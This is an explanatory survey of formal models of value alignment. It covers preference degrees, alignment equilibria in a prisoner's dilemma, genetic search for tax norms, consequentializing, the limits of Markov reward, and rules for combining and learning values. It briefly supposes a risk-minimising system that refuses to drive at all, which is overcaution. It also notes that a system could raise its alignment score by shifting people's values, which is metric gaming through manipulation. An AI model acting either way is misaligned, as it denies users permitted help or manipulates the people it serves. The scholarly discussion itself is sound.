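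Because of telescoping, a path with a crisis in the middle can score the same as a calm one. Sierra and colleagues suggest looking at the variance of the degrees for people who prefer steady improvement. Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, exclude some paths altogether. Their example is a tanker truck supplying four villages in a drought. They grade each state by how equally the water is spread over the 2,335 inhabitants, using 1 minus the Gini index, and average these grades along the path. Averaging grades instead of changes makes a crisis count in proportion to how long it lasts, but a plan with a good average could still leave a village without enough water for basic needs at some point.

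They therefore consider two extra conditions. One requires every step to lead to a state whose grade is within a margin $\epsilon$ of the best grade reachable at that step. The other requires every state on the path to have a grade of at least $\tau$. Neither condition guarantees that people have enough water, because the grades measure only equality. If every inhabitant had 5 litres, the state would get the top grade of 1, although Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite a need of 50 to 100 litres per person per day. Guaranteeing a minimum supply therefore requires a separate condition. Values that depend on history, such as keeping promises, require more information about the path than a list of state grades provides.

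### When agents choose their strategies

A norm's score depends on how agents behave under it, and agents with different values will behave differently. In *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, Montes and Sierra study this in the untaxed game. They define an alignment equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its alignment score by changing only its own strategy. If the game lasts one round and the payoffs serve as preference degrees, this is the Nash equilibrium. An outcome has Pareto optimal alignment if no other set of strategies would raise one agent's score without lowering another's.

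Each agent cares about either equality or personal gain. Equality is scored by the Gini formula and personal gain by the evenly spaced payoff scale, both described earlier. Montes and Sierra estimated the scores from 10,000 paths of ten rounds. In one set of experiments, both agents cooperate at random with fixed probabilities. In another, only the second agent acts at random, while the first follows one of three rules based on the previous round: tit-for-tat (copy the other agent's last move), mostly cooperate (defect only if both defected last time) or mostly defect (cooperate only if both cooperated last time).

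| First agent values | Second agent values | Both act at random | First agent follows a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Same probability of cooperating; some cases Pareto optimal | Both cooperate; Pareto optimal |
| Gain | Gain | Both defect; not Pareto optimal | Both defect; not Pareto optimal |
| Gain | Equality | Both defect; not Pareto optimal | Both defect; not Pareto optimal |
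| Equality | Gain | Both defect; not Pareto optimal | Both cooperate; Pareto optimal |

When both agents act at random, one agent who values gain is enough to make defection the equilibrium. That agent does best by defecting whatever the other does, and the agent who values equality does best by doing the same. Neither agent can bring about mutual cooperation alone, although it would raise the first agent's score from −1/3 to 1/3 and leave the second's at 1.

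When one agent follows a rule, the outcome depends on what that agent values. If it values equality, it can use tit-for-tat. The other agent then does best by cooperating, even if it values only gain, because lasting cooperation yields 6 a round and lasting defection only 3.

Two of these results need correction. Montes and Sierra find infinitely many equilibria when both random players value equality, one for every shared probability of cooperating. This cannot be right for a single round, where equality depends only on whether the two moves match, so the best reply to someone who cooperates 70% of the time is to always cooperate. Over ten rounds, the best reply is closer to the other agent's probability but generally doesn't equal it. The reported equilibria are probably approximations that looked exact on the experiment's 10-by-10 grid of probabilities.

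Montes and Sierra also list two rules for the first agent in every equilibrium, but when anyone values gain, only one of the two meets their definition. For example, they pair tit-for-tat with constant defection, but the defector could raise its own score by cooperating, so only mostly defect gives an equilibrium. They also pair mostly cooperate with a partner who values gain and always cooperates. The first agent's opening move is random. If it opens by cooperating, a partner who always defects gets 9 each round, and if it opens by defecting, both agents get 3. The partner would therefore average 6 a round by always defecting, slightly more than the 5.7 it gets by always cooperating, so only tit-for-tat gives an equilibrium. These corrections do not change the outcomes in the right-hand column of the table. Montes and Sierra leave open when an alignment equilibrium exists.

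### Searching for the best norms

Once norms have scores, a computer can search for the norm with the highest one. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra do this for the rates and penalties of a tax system, and they simplify the score first. Instead of averaging over transitions, they take the expected grade of the final state:

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{N,v} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_v(\text{final state})\big],$$

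where $N$ is a set of norms and $f_v$ is the grade of a state by value $v$. This is closer to the earlier score than it looks. If each preference degree is half the difference between two grades, the degrees telescope, and their average over $l$ steps is the final grade minus the starting grade, divided by $2l$. All the candidate norms start from the same conditions and run for the same number of steps, so both scores rank them in the same order.

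The example has 200 agents with random starting wealth between 0 and 100. Ten of them always try to evade tax. In each of ten rounds, the tax system taxes wealth at a separate rate for each fifth of the population, from poorest to richest. The money collected grows by 5%, and the system pays it back to the five groups in fixed shares. Two other parameters set the chance of catching an evader, which cannot exceed 50%, and the size of the fine.

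The grade for equality is again 1 minus twice the Gini index. "Fairness" means that evaders should end up poor, so its grade rises from −1 to 1 as the share of evaders in the poorest fifth increases. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of 100 candidate tax systems and estimates each one's score from 500 sampled paths. It then combines the parameters of high-scoring candidates to produce the next population.

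| Tax system | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No change from the start | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Best found for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Best found for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Best found for the lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Scores higher than 0.95 and 0.93 may be possible, because the search was set to stop once a candidate passed 0.9. The equality-seeking system improves fairness by 0.31 relative to the starting state, since about 36% of evaders end up in the poorest fifth, compared with about 20% at the start. Its fairness score is still negative, and Montes and Sierra describe it as very neglectful of fairness. The fairness-seeking system works partly by taxing the richest two fifths at 72% and 66% and paying 42% of the fund to the middle fifth. Most law-abiding agents finish in the lower half of the wealth range, but this does not lower the fairness grade, which depends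 only on where the evaders are.

Montes and Sierra measure how much each norm contributes to the improvement using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. They had first applied it to norms in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*. A norm's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that norm is added, taken over every order in which the norms could be added. The tax rates account for 0.50 of the 0.61 improvement in equality, and the redistribution rule for only 0.03. Montes and Sierra infer that equality increases as soon as the system collects the taxes.

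The Gini index does not change when everyone loses the same share of wealth. That property made the flat tax irrelevant in the prisoner's dilemma, and it also counts against this reading. The equality-seeking system taxes the five groups at fairly similar rates, between 20% and 35%, so collecting the tax can have only a small effect on inequality. Most of the equalising must come from paying the money back in roughly equal amounts. The calculation attributes little of the effect to redistribution because Montes and Sierra "remove" it by replacing its parameters with equal shares of 20% for each group, which leaves the rule almost unchanged.

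Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, extend this kind of search to several values at once and to groups of agents with different values. In the tax example, however, evaders keep evading no matter how high the fine, and nobody else starts. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to change with the mix of agents and how they reason. A norm that scores well today may also stop scoring well as the population changes. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, point out that a match between a system's norms and its members' values is not permanent, because members come and go and both values and norms evolve. They propose detecting mismatches as they arise, then refining the norms or influencing the members' values. Influencing values changes the preference degrees, so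 a system could raise its alignment score without changing its norms.

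## What an ordering of states leaves out

Preference degrees and alignment scores both start from comparisons between states. Some values do not seem to fit that form, because they concern how a state came about: whether Ben kept his promise, whether the town held a vote before it installed the cameras, or whether a worker earned her money or stole it. The objection has three premises:

1. Some values favour one history over another, even when both end in the same way.
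2. Two histories can end in the same state.
3. An ordering of states gives each state one rank, regardless of what led to it.

If all three are true, no ordering of states can express such values.

The untaxed prisoner's dilemma illustrates the second premise. If both agents cooperate in the first round and both defect in the second, their wealth goes from (0, 0) to (6, 6) and then to (9, 9). If only the second agent defects in the first round and only the first agent defects in the second round, their wealth goes from (0, 0) to (0, 9) and then to (9, 9). Each agent betrays a cooperating partner in the second history but not in the first. Someone who objects to betrayal will prefer the first history, even though both end in the same state.

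Comparing states step by step still leaves out how each change came about. If Ben owes Anna 100 euros and the states record only how much money each person has, Ben repaying Anna and Anna taking the money from his wallet get the same degree.

A defender of the model can deny the second premise. If a state describes the whole world, then after a theft it includes Anna's memory of it and Ben's complaint to the police. This reply works for events that leave traces, but not for a promise to a dying friend that nobody else heard and that the survivor has since forgotten. It also helps little with software, whose states record far less.

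### Writing the history into the state

The usual reply is to make the history part of the state. Two different histories then never end in the same state, so an ordering can rank them differently. But this greatly increases the number of states. After ten rounds of the untaxed game, there are 121 possible pairs of wealth but 1,048,576 possible histories. Assigning a degree to every pair of states would take 14,641 numbers if the states record only wealth, and about 1.1 trillion if they include histories.

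Most values depend on only part of the history, so the state need only record that part. Recording whether anyone has betrayed a cooperating partner takes one yes-or-no entry, which at most doubles the number of states. Promises add more states because each may be pending, kept or broken, so ten of them multiply the number by up to $3^{10}$, or 59,049. Someone also has to decide in advance which past events matter. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that without such careful work, a reward function cannot easily express even the desire to keep a promise.

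The other drawback is that the model may no longer rule out any behavior, since even an agent that does nothing maximizes some utility function. Suppose a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases explains it perfectly. But if the function gives 0 to every other sequence, we can't tell from it whether the shopper likes apples.

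### Consequentializing

Moral philosophers have debated the same move under the name "consequentializing". To consequentialize a theory that seems to judge acts by something other than their results is to restate it as a theory about results. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to take the features of an action that the theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences". If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this works for any plausible theory.

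If it worked for every theory, Brown objects, consequentialism would be empty. "An act is right if it maximizes the good" would tell us no more than "an act is right if it is right". Brown argues that the recipe has limits, even if we count the entire history of the world as part of an act's outcome. On Brown's definition, a consequentialist theory ranks all possible worlds in a single complete order and permits exactly the best ones available. Some familiar theories do not fit:

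- **Rights as constraints.** Suppose a theory forbids each person to violate rights, even to prevent violations by others. Anna and Ben each have to choose between a world in which Anna violates a right and a world in which Ben does. The theory tells Anna to choose the world in which Ben does it, and tells Ben to choose the other, so no single ranking gives both verdicts.
- **Absolute prohibitions.** If a theory forbids every violation of a right, and someone cannot avoid violating one, then every option is wrong. A complete ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top.
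- **Settling for good enough.** Suppose a theory permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one available. If the options have well-being of 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so 100 is permissible and 80 is not. If the options are 100, 80 and 60, both 100 and 80 are permissible. The first choice implies that 100 ranks above 80, and the second that they tie.

In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard disputes Brown's conclusion about rights and argues that a ranking shared by all agents is consistent with constraints that apply to each agent personally.

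The model of Sierra and colleagues handles rights more easily, because every preference in it belongs to a particular agent. Anna can rank her own violations of rights last, and Ben can do the same with his. The difficulty returns when a system merges their orderings into one, which is also where Amartya Sen's liberal paradox arises. Absolute prohibitions are harder to accommodate. Dreier's method gives them a weight that no amount of other good can offset, but in an average of degrees between −1 and 1, enough good steps can always offset a violation. If one broken promise scores −1 and the next eleven steps score 0.1 each, the average is positive.

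Brown thinks these limits are good news for consequentialism because they show that it has content. A preference model has content only if someone fixes the description of the states before looking at the choices. If the modeller can add another detail to the states whenever a choice doesn't fit, no choice can contradict the model.

Some philosophers accept that the recipe works but see little point in it. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats whether we should consequentialize a theory as more important than whether we can, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the objection that the resulting theories are gimmicky. These concerns matter more to a philosopher who wants to know why promises are binding than to an engineer writing software to choose a route. The software needs the right verdicts, and a contrived ranking can supply them.

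### Tasks that no reward on current states can express

The same problem can be stated precisely in reinforcement learning, which trains software with numerical rewards. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on anything earlier. If a system adds up preference degrees along a path, each degree is a Markov reward.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. A task could be a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state), a partial ordering of policies or a partial ordering of paths. They proved that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

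Their smallest interesting example has two states with two actions in each. The designer accepts only the two policies that use each action in exactly one state. To see why no reward works, suppose the agent visits the two states in turn. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the total reward it collects in the first state from always taking action 1 or action 2 there, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the same totals for the second state. The acceptable policies are worth $u_1 + v_2$ and $u_2 + v_1$, and the unacceptable ones $u_1 + v_1$ and $u_2 + v_2$. Since

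$$(u_1 + v_2) + (u_2 + v_1) = (u_1 + v_1) + (u_2 + v_2),$$

the acceptable policies cannot both be worth more than both of the others. The same equation defeats a designer who wants the agent to take the same action in both states, as a fair official would with two equivalent applications. A reward can make granting or refusing attractive in each case, but it cannot reward consistency between cases unless the state records what the official did before.

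Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting no reward could express some of the sets. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, so a designer can test a small model before relying on it. But a reward that works in one environment may fail in another, and some tasks can be expressed in each of several environments only by using different rewards.

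Not every impossibility matters in practice. One counterexample, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses, requires a reward to separate two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. A later paper, *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), proves that several rewards together can characterize any set of policies of the type Abel and colleagues studied. In the two-state example, one reward could count uses of action 1 and another uses of action 2, and the acceptable policies would be those with both totals above zero.

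*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares Markov rewards with reward machines, which keep track of relevant past events, and with temporal logic, a language for statements such as "A never happens before B". Both alternatives can produce an ordering of policies that Markov rewards cannot. But temporal logic can't fully replace Markov rewards, because they can produce at least one ordering that it cannot.

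### Preferences built from values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main objection is that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and adding history to the states does not answer it. A preference only ranks one option above another. Values such as honesty, health or beauty explain the ranking, and they both describe and evaluate a thing. A system given only the ranking will have trouble predicting what people would endorse in a new situation.

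Suppose Anna values equal pay because unequal pay is unfair, and Ben values it because unequal pay causes resentment. They agree on how to rank all firms that publish their salaries. But if a firm hides a pay gap so well that nobody will ever find out, Anna still objects and Ben does not.

The preference model can represent the difference between Anna and Ben, because their complete orderings differ once the states record who knows about the gap. But this doesn't explain how a system could learn a complete ordering. In practice, the system has a sample of comparisons and must guess the rest, and knowing people's reasons helps it do that.

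Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a human decision in three stages: evaluate the options by each value, weigh the values against each other where possible, and then decide. Sierra and colleagues' model is similar, since it scores each value separately before combining them. The main difference is that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' weighing stage may leave options unranked if the values have no common scale.

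Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward function for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. They would align AI systems that have a broader role with norms suited to that role, negotiated by the people with a stake in it, rather than with preferences. A good assistant, for example, admits uncertainty about what its user wants, leaves hard choices to the user and refuses to harm others. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories. Aggregating those preferences would favour building the model, but a norm could give copyright holders a veto.

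Preferences still matter under this proposal. An assistant has to learn what its user prefers, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say, and people who negotiate over norms need to prefer some norms to others. The alignment score is one tool for comparing norms. Existing norms are not a sufficient guide on their own either, since many are oppressive, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Thick models of value

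In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend this criticism to institutions such as markets and regulators. They object that preferences mix values with addiction, social pressure and passing fads. Someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether out of ambition or under pressure from others. Economists have tried to "launder" preferences by correcting for bias or missing information, but Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding what counts as a bias already requires a judgement about what is good for people.

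One proposal is to use "thick" models, which restrict what can count as a value without saying which values are right. A model can limit values to a certain subject or format, tie them to actual social practices, test whether they serve a basic function across different situations, or require a new value to improve on an old one.

Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to when deciding a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up with considerations such as whether the girl could consult trusted mentors. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser, and the method combines these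 judgements into a graph. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans considered the process and the output fair, even if their own value did not win.

That figure measures acceptance, not whether the method found people's real values. Klingefjord also co-authored the 2025 proposal. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

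Defenders of preferences can also point out that judging one value wiser than another is itself a pairwise comparison. The method changes what people compare and how carefully they think first, but it still has to aggregate their rankings. To apply the filter, someone must decide that "acquiring wealth" is only a means to other ends and that a slogan such as "family values" does not yet express a value, and they may exclude something others care about deeply. A plain preference model excludes nothing, so it counts preferences produced by addiction or manipulation, but it also protects people whose values the designer does not share.

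### Preferences that change or adapt

The definition of a preference degree gives each preference an agent and a value but no date. People's preferences change as they learn, reflect, drift or deliberately take up a new way of life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, note that people also adjust their preferences to what is available to them. A system that gives the most to those with the strongest preferences could therefore pass over people who have stopped hoping for anything better.

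Suppose a woman who has never had a chance to study scores a university place at 0.1 for learning and −0.3 for lost income, a total of −0.2. After a year at university, she scores the learning at 0.8, which raises the total to +0.5. A man scores a gambling app at −0.5 before he uses it and +0.6 after a month. (All these numbers are invented.) Both people come to favour a change they had opposed. Most people would trust her later score and his earlier one, but the scores alone don't justify treating the two cases differently.

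Several rules for choosing whose scores count are available, and each has problems:

- **Current preferences** respect what people want now. But a system that optimizes for them may shift them in undesirable ways, and they may reflect past deprivation.
- **Informed preferences** are those a person would have with more knowledge or reflection. They deal well with the woman who did not know what studying was like. They do not help when someone changes without becoming better informed.
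- **All of a person's preferences over time** can be combined as if each period of life were a separate agent. A plain average gives +0.15 for the university place and +0.05 for the app, so it approves both.

Edelman and colleagues would ask whether the later value corrects an error or omission in the earlier one. This test plausibly separates the student from the gambler, but it comes from outside the preferences. Whoever applies it gains power over people whose preferences fail it. This is the best argument for relying on what people want now, even when they have adapted to hardship.

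Much current practice settles the question by default. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that the main methods for training language models on human preferences fix those preferences when developers collect the data. The deployed model then relies on them even as its users and the world change.

Putting a date on every preference would make the choice explicit, but we would still have to decide which dates count. Later preferences can also depend on the decision itself. The woman will be glad of the university place if she gets it, but if she is refused, she may go on scoring it at −0.2, and her later preferences will then support the refusal.

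## Combining the values of one agent

One person's values can favour opposite sides of a choice, even at a single moment. Using security and privacy as an example, Sierra and colleagues ask how strongly an agent prefers one state to another by both values together, given how strongly it prefers that state by each. Anna scored the cameras in the park at 0.6 for security and −0.2 for privacy. A plain average of her scores gave 0.2, but other rules for combining them give different results.

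To compare them, suppose the town has three plans for the park, and Anna scores each resulting state from 0 to 1 on security and privacy, in that order. Full camera coverage gets (1, 0), no surveillance gets (0, 1), and better lighting with an occasional patrol gets (0.45, 0.45).

| Rule | How it ranks states with grades $x_v$ | Anna's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | By $\sum_v w_v x_v$ | Cameras if security has more weight, no surveillance if privacy has more |
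| Strict priority | By the most important value, using the next value only to break ties | Cameras if security comes first |
| Worst value first | By $\min_v x_v$ | Lighting |
| Thresholds | Drops every state with $x_v < \tau_v$ for some value, then ranks the rest by another rule | Lighting, if both thresholds are 0.4 |
| Dominance | Above another state only if at least as good by every value and better by one | None, since all three plans are unranked |

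### Weights as exchange rates

The weighted sum of preference degrees is $\mathrm{Prf}_V = \sum_v w_v\,\mathrm{Prf}_v$, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. It suits everyday trade-offs such as the driver's choice of route. The motorway is 0.3 worse on efficiency but 0.8 better on sustainability, so it is preferred even though efficiency has twice the weight.

The weight of 2 is an exchange rate, meaning that the driver will give up one unit of efficiency for anything more than two units of sustainability. The weight therefore depends on the units. If measuring time in a smaller unit doubles the efficiency scores, the weight has to fall from 2 to 1 to keep the driver's preferences the same, even though the two values then look equally important. The weight cannot be determined from a questionnaire that asks how important efficiency is without mentioning units.

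Adding scores also assumes that the exchange rate between any two values does not depend on the levels of the others. When two options have the same grade on some value, that grade adds equally to both totals and cannot affect which is higher. Ben's preferences may violate this assumption. He would give up a little privacy for much more security under a government bound by law, but not under a dictatorship, because the police would use the cameras against the government's opponents. If the rule of law is one of his values, no fixed set of weights can represent his preferences.

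With three or more values, this independence condition and some technical assumptions, such as continuity, guarantee that an additive score exists. Two values need a further consistency condition. But the score may be a curved function of the original grades. Fixed weights on those grades also require each extra unit of a value to count the same, however much of it the person already has.

Even when these conditions hold, a weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one value make up for any loss on another. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) describes the view that economic gains cannot make up for some losses, such as the loss of a human life. People who hold this view will reject a weighted sum whatever the weights.

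### A compromise that no weights select

A weighted sum can never select the lighting plan. If security has weight $w$ and privacy has weight $1-w$, full camera coverage scores $w$, no surveillance scores $1-w$, and lighting always scores 0.45. Since $w$ and $1-w$ sum to 1, at least one of the other plans scores 0.5 or more. Yet neither of those plans is better than lighting on both values. On a graph of the grades, lighting lies below the line segment joining the other two plans, and a weighted sum never selects a point below such a segment. The worst-value rule selects lighting because its lower grade is 0.45, while the lower grade of each other plan is 0.

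The same limit applies in multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which software receives a separate reward for each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that researchers often assume a weighted sum because it simplifies the calculation. Taking the weighted sum at each step and adding up the results gives the same answer as taking the weighted sum of the final totals, so software can merge the rewards at each step and learn as if there were only one. This doesn't work for the minimum. If one step earns (1, 0) and the next earns (0, 1), the total is (1, 1), which has a minimum of 1, but adding up the minimum at each step gives 0.

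How much this matters depends partly on whether the choice recurs. Tossing a coin between full coverage and no surveillance gives an expected grade of 0.5 on each value, which is higher than lighting's grade on either. A driver who chooses a route every morning can get such an average by alternating. If the town decides about the park only once, it gets a grade of 0 on one value whichever way the coin lands.

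The worst-value rule prefers lighting to a plan graded (0.44, 1), even though that plan is almost as good on security and much better on privacy. The rule also requires a common scale for the levels of security and privacy, so that we can tell which is lower, whereas a weighted sum needs only an exchange rate between differences in one and differences in the other.

The rule also goes wrong if we apply it to changes instead of states. Installing the cameras scores 0.6 and −0.2 for Anna, so the minimum is −0.2, which counts against installing them. If reversing a change flips the signs of its scores, removing the cameras scores −0.6 and 0.2, so the minimum is −0.6, which counts against removing them. The rule therefore keeps the park as it is, with or without cameras. We can avoid this by grading each state by its lowest score and then comparing the grades.

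### Priorities, minimum levels and dominance

Several designs for moral software use strict priority. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) sorts values into priority levels and compares plans one level at a time. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that face moral conflicts, arranges norms in "morality chains". One chain puts avoiding personal harm above minimising harm, and another reverses the order.

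Strict priority is appealing because no amount of a lesser good can outweigh the most important value. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses it to rank an instruction to shut down above whatever task an AI system is helping with, and "don't kill" above "take the car and fetch me a coffee". A large weight on the top value has the same effect only if nonzero differences on that value cannot be arbitrarily small. If they are always at least 0.01, and differences on the other value never exceed 1, any weight ratio above 100 is enough.

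Strict priority works badly with precise measurements because exact ties are rare, so the lesser values almost never count. A driver who puts efficiency strictly first must take the city route even if it saves only one second and burns twice the fuel. Risk makes this worse, because every car journey has some chance of killing someone. A system that gave strict priority to minimising that chance would refuse to drive anywhere if it could stay at home. The 2025 paper concedes that vague instructions and uncertain outcomes make strict priorities substantially harder to apply.

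Thresholds limit one value's priority over another to a certain range. In Chang's example, no amount of chocolate could outweigh the use of one's limbs above some level, perhaps the use of a big toe, but below that level a very large amount could. Moderate versions of duty-based ethics similarly forbid lying for ordinary benefits but allow it to prevent a nuclear holocaust.

In the drought example, a planner could require at least 50 litres of water per person per day and choose the most equal of the plans that meet this requirement. This rule excludes a plan that provides 49 litres, even if it is much better in every other respect. If no plan provides 50, the rule selects nothing, so the planner needs a second rule for emergencies.

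Dominance doesn't require weights or a common scale. It correctly ranks lighting above a plan graded (0.4, 0.4), but it doesn't identify the best of Anna's three plans. It also becomes less useful as the list of values grows. If two states differed at random on ten independent values, one would dominate the other in only 1 case in 512. Counting the values on which each state does better would rank more pairs, but these rankings can form cycles, as majority votes can.

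### When neither option seems better

Philosophers disagree about whether the pairs that dominance leaves unranked have a ranking at all. The main argument that some do not is the small-improvement argument, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist:

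1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. A slightly improved legal career, say with a little more pay, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical one.

If the original careers were equally good, the improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, which contradicts the third premise. So neither original career is better than the other, and they are not equally good. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because it gives each career a number, and if the two numbers are equal, any improvement to one career makes its number higher.

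Some philosophers reply that either one career is better or the two are exactly equal, but we do not know which. Others argue that the meaning of words such as "better" rules out incommensurability. A third reply appeals to vagueness. It may be indeterminate which career is better, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, holds that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. John Broome goes further, arguing that vagueness is incompatible with incommensurability, but his argument depends on a disputed principle about comparisons.

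Derek Parfit and James Griffin accept that the careers are not exactly equal but call them roughly equal, so that a small improvement need not make one better than the other. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equally good. To compare the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, becomes slightly less creative at each step, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. If a small difference of one kind cannot make comparable things incomparable, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. *Parity and comparability* (2016) objects that this premise may assume what Chang is trying to prove.

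How software should respond to a hard choice depends on which reply is correct. If the problem is ignorance, the software should look for more information. If it is vagueness or parity, more information may not help, and the software could leave the choice to the user. A range of weights, instead of a single set, can represent such cases. One state then ranks above another only if it scores higher under every set of weights in the range. If the weight on security can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, neither full coverage nor no surveillance ranks above the other, and this remains true if security under full coverage rises from 1 to 1.01.

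Software that works this way must not treat unranked options as interchangeable. Otherwise, it could swap the improved legal career for the musical one, then swap that for the original legal career, and end up with a worse option than it started with. To avoid this, it has to keep track of options it has already given up.

A preference degree concerns one value at a time, so its definition allows unranked pairs of states. Averaging the degrees ranks every pair, because it treats a unit of security as equal to a unit of privacy. This fits Sierra and colleagues' view that consequentialism requires commensurable values, but Chang disputes that view. What counts as the best outcome can vary from one choice to another, so seeking it does not require a single unit for all choices. Two things can also be ranked without a common unit.

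### Choosing norms from an order of values

Some researchers treat a society's values like those of a single agent and try to choose norms using only a ranking of those values. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) assumes a complete order without ties. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) allows a partial order, so a regulator can leave two values unranked relative to each other.

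Serramia and colleagues still convert the order of values into numbers. The utility of a value is a random number between 0 and 1 plus the utilities of the values immediately below it, so a higher-ranked value always has a higher utility. A norm gains the utility of each value it promotes and loses the utility of each value it demotes, in proportion to how strongly it promotes or demotes that value. A solver then searches for the compatible set of norms with the highest total. They acknowledge that if the regulator doesn't rank two values relative to each other, the random numbers determine which counts for more.

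In the paper's example, norms for an airport border affect free movement and safety. If the regulator leaves these two values unranked, chance decides whether opening the border has a positive or a negative score. When free movement ranks first, the paper reports two best solutions, which combine free crossing with a form for either locals or visitors. The formula for value support gives a different result. If the random numbers for free movement and safety are $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, free crossing scores $(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)-\epsilon_2=\epsilon_1$ and each form scores $-\epsilon_1$, so free crossing alone should be the best solution. The reported solutions make sense only if we ignore the values that each norm demotes.

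Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, criticise the 2018 method for favouring values that many norms support. For example, if the top value has a utility of 1 and a lower one has 0.5, three norms that support the lower value outweigh one that supports the top value. Their replacement uses only which values each norm promotes, not how strongly, and compares sets of norms by strict priority. It also requires a complete ranking of the values, whereas the 2018 method let the regulator leave pairs unranked. In the 2020 version of the border example, free crossing is incompatible with every check, so ranking free movement even slightly above safety removes the identity, security and customs checks together.

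### Learning interpretations and weights from choices

Software can try to infer people's weights from what they do instead of asking for them. In their 2026 study of single agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this in two stages. They assume that a path's score on each value is the sum of its steps' scores, that the agent combines values in a weighted sum with no negative weights, and that it chooses rationally according to that sum.

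The first stage learns what each value means. Observed choices are not enough for this, because someone who always picks option $a$ over $b$ and $c$ reveals nothing about how $b$ compares with $c$. The software instead receives pairs of paths, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, with a label $y$ for how much better $\tau$ is by one value:

$$y = \frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)} + e^{A(\tau')}}.$$

Here $A$ is the path's score on that value. A label of 0.5 means the paths are equally good, and 0.73 means $\tau$ is better by about one unit. The labels are therefore cardinal, and a neural network learns scores that reproduce them. When exact labels are unavailable, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest approximating them from people's ratings of each path. But if raters rate comfort more generously than efficiency, the weights will reflect that difference and be a poor guide to what a person cares about.

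The second stage learns one agent's weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. The software starts with arbitrary weights and works out how an agent with those weights would act. It then adjusts the weights until the simulated agent takes each action in each state as often as the observed agent does.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages on simulated agents whose true scores and weights they knew. In the Firefighters test, an agent in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving as many people as possible at all costs). In Roadworld, a driver who values sustainability, comfort and efficiency crosses a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai. The accuracy figures show how often the learned functions matched the true preference between two randomly selected paths.

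| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Learned meanings with the true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Learned meanings with learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |
| Recovery of the true weights | Within about 0.002 | Sometimes far off |

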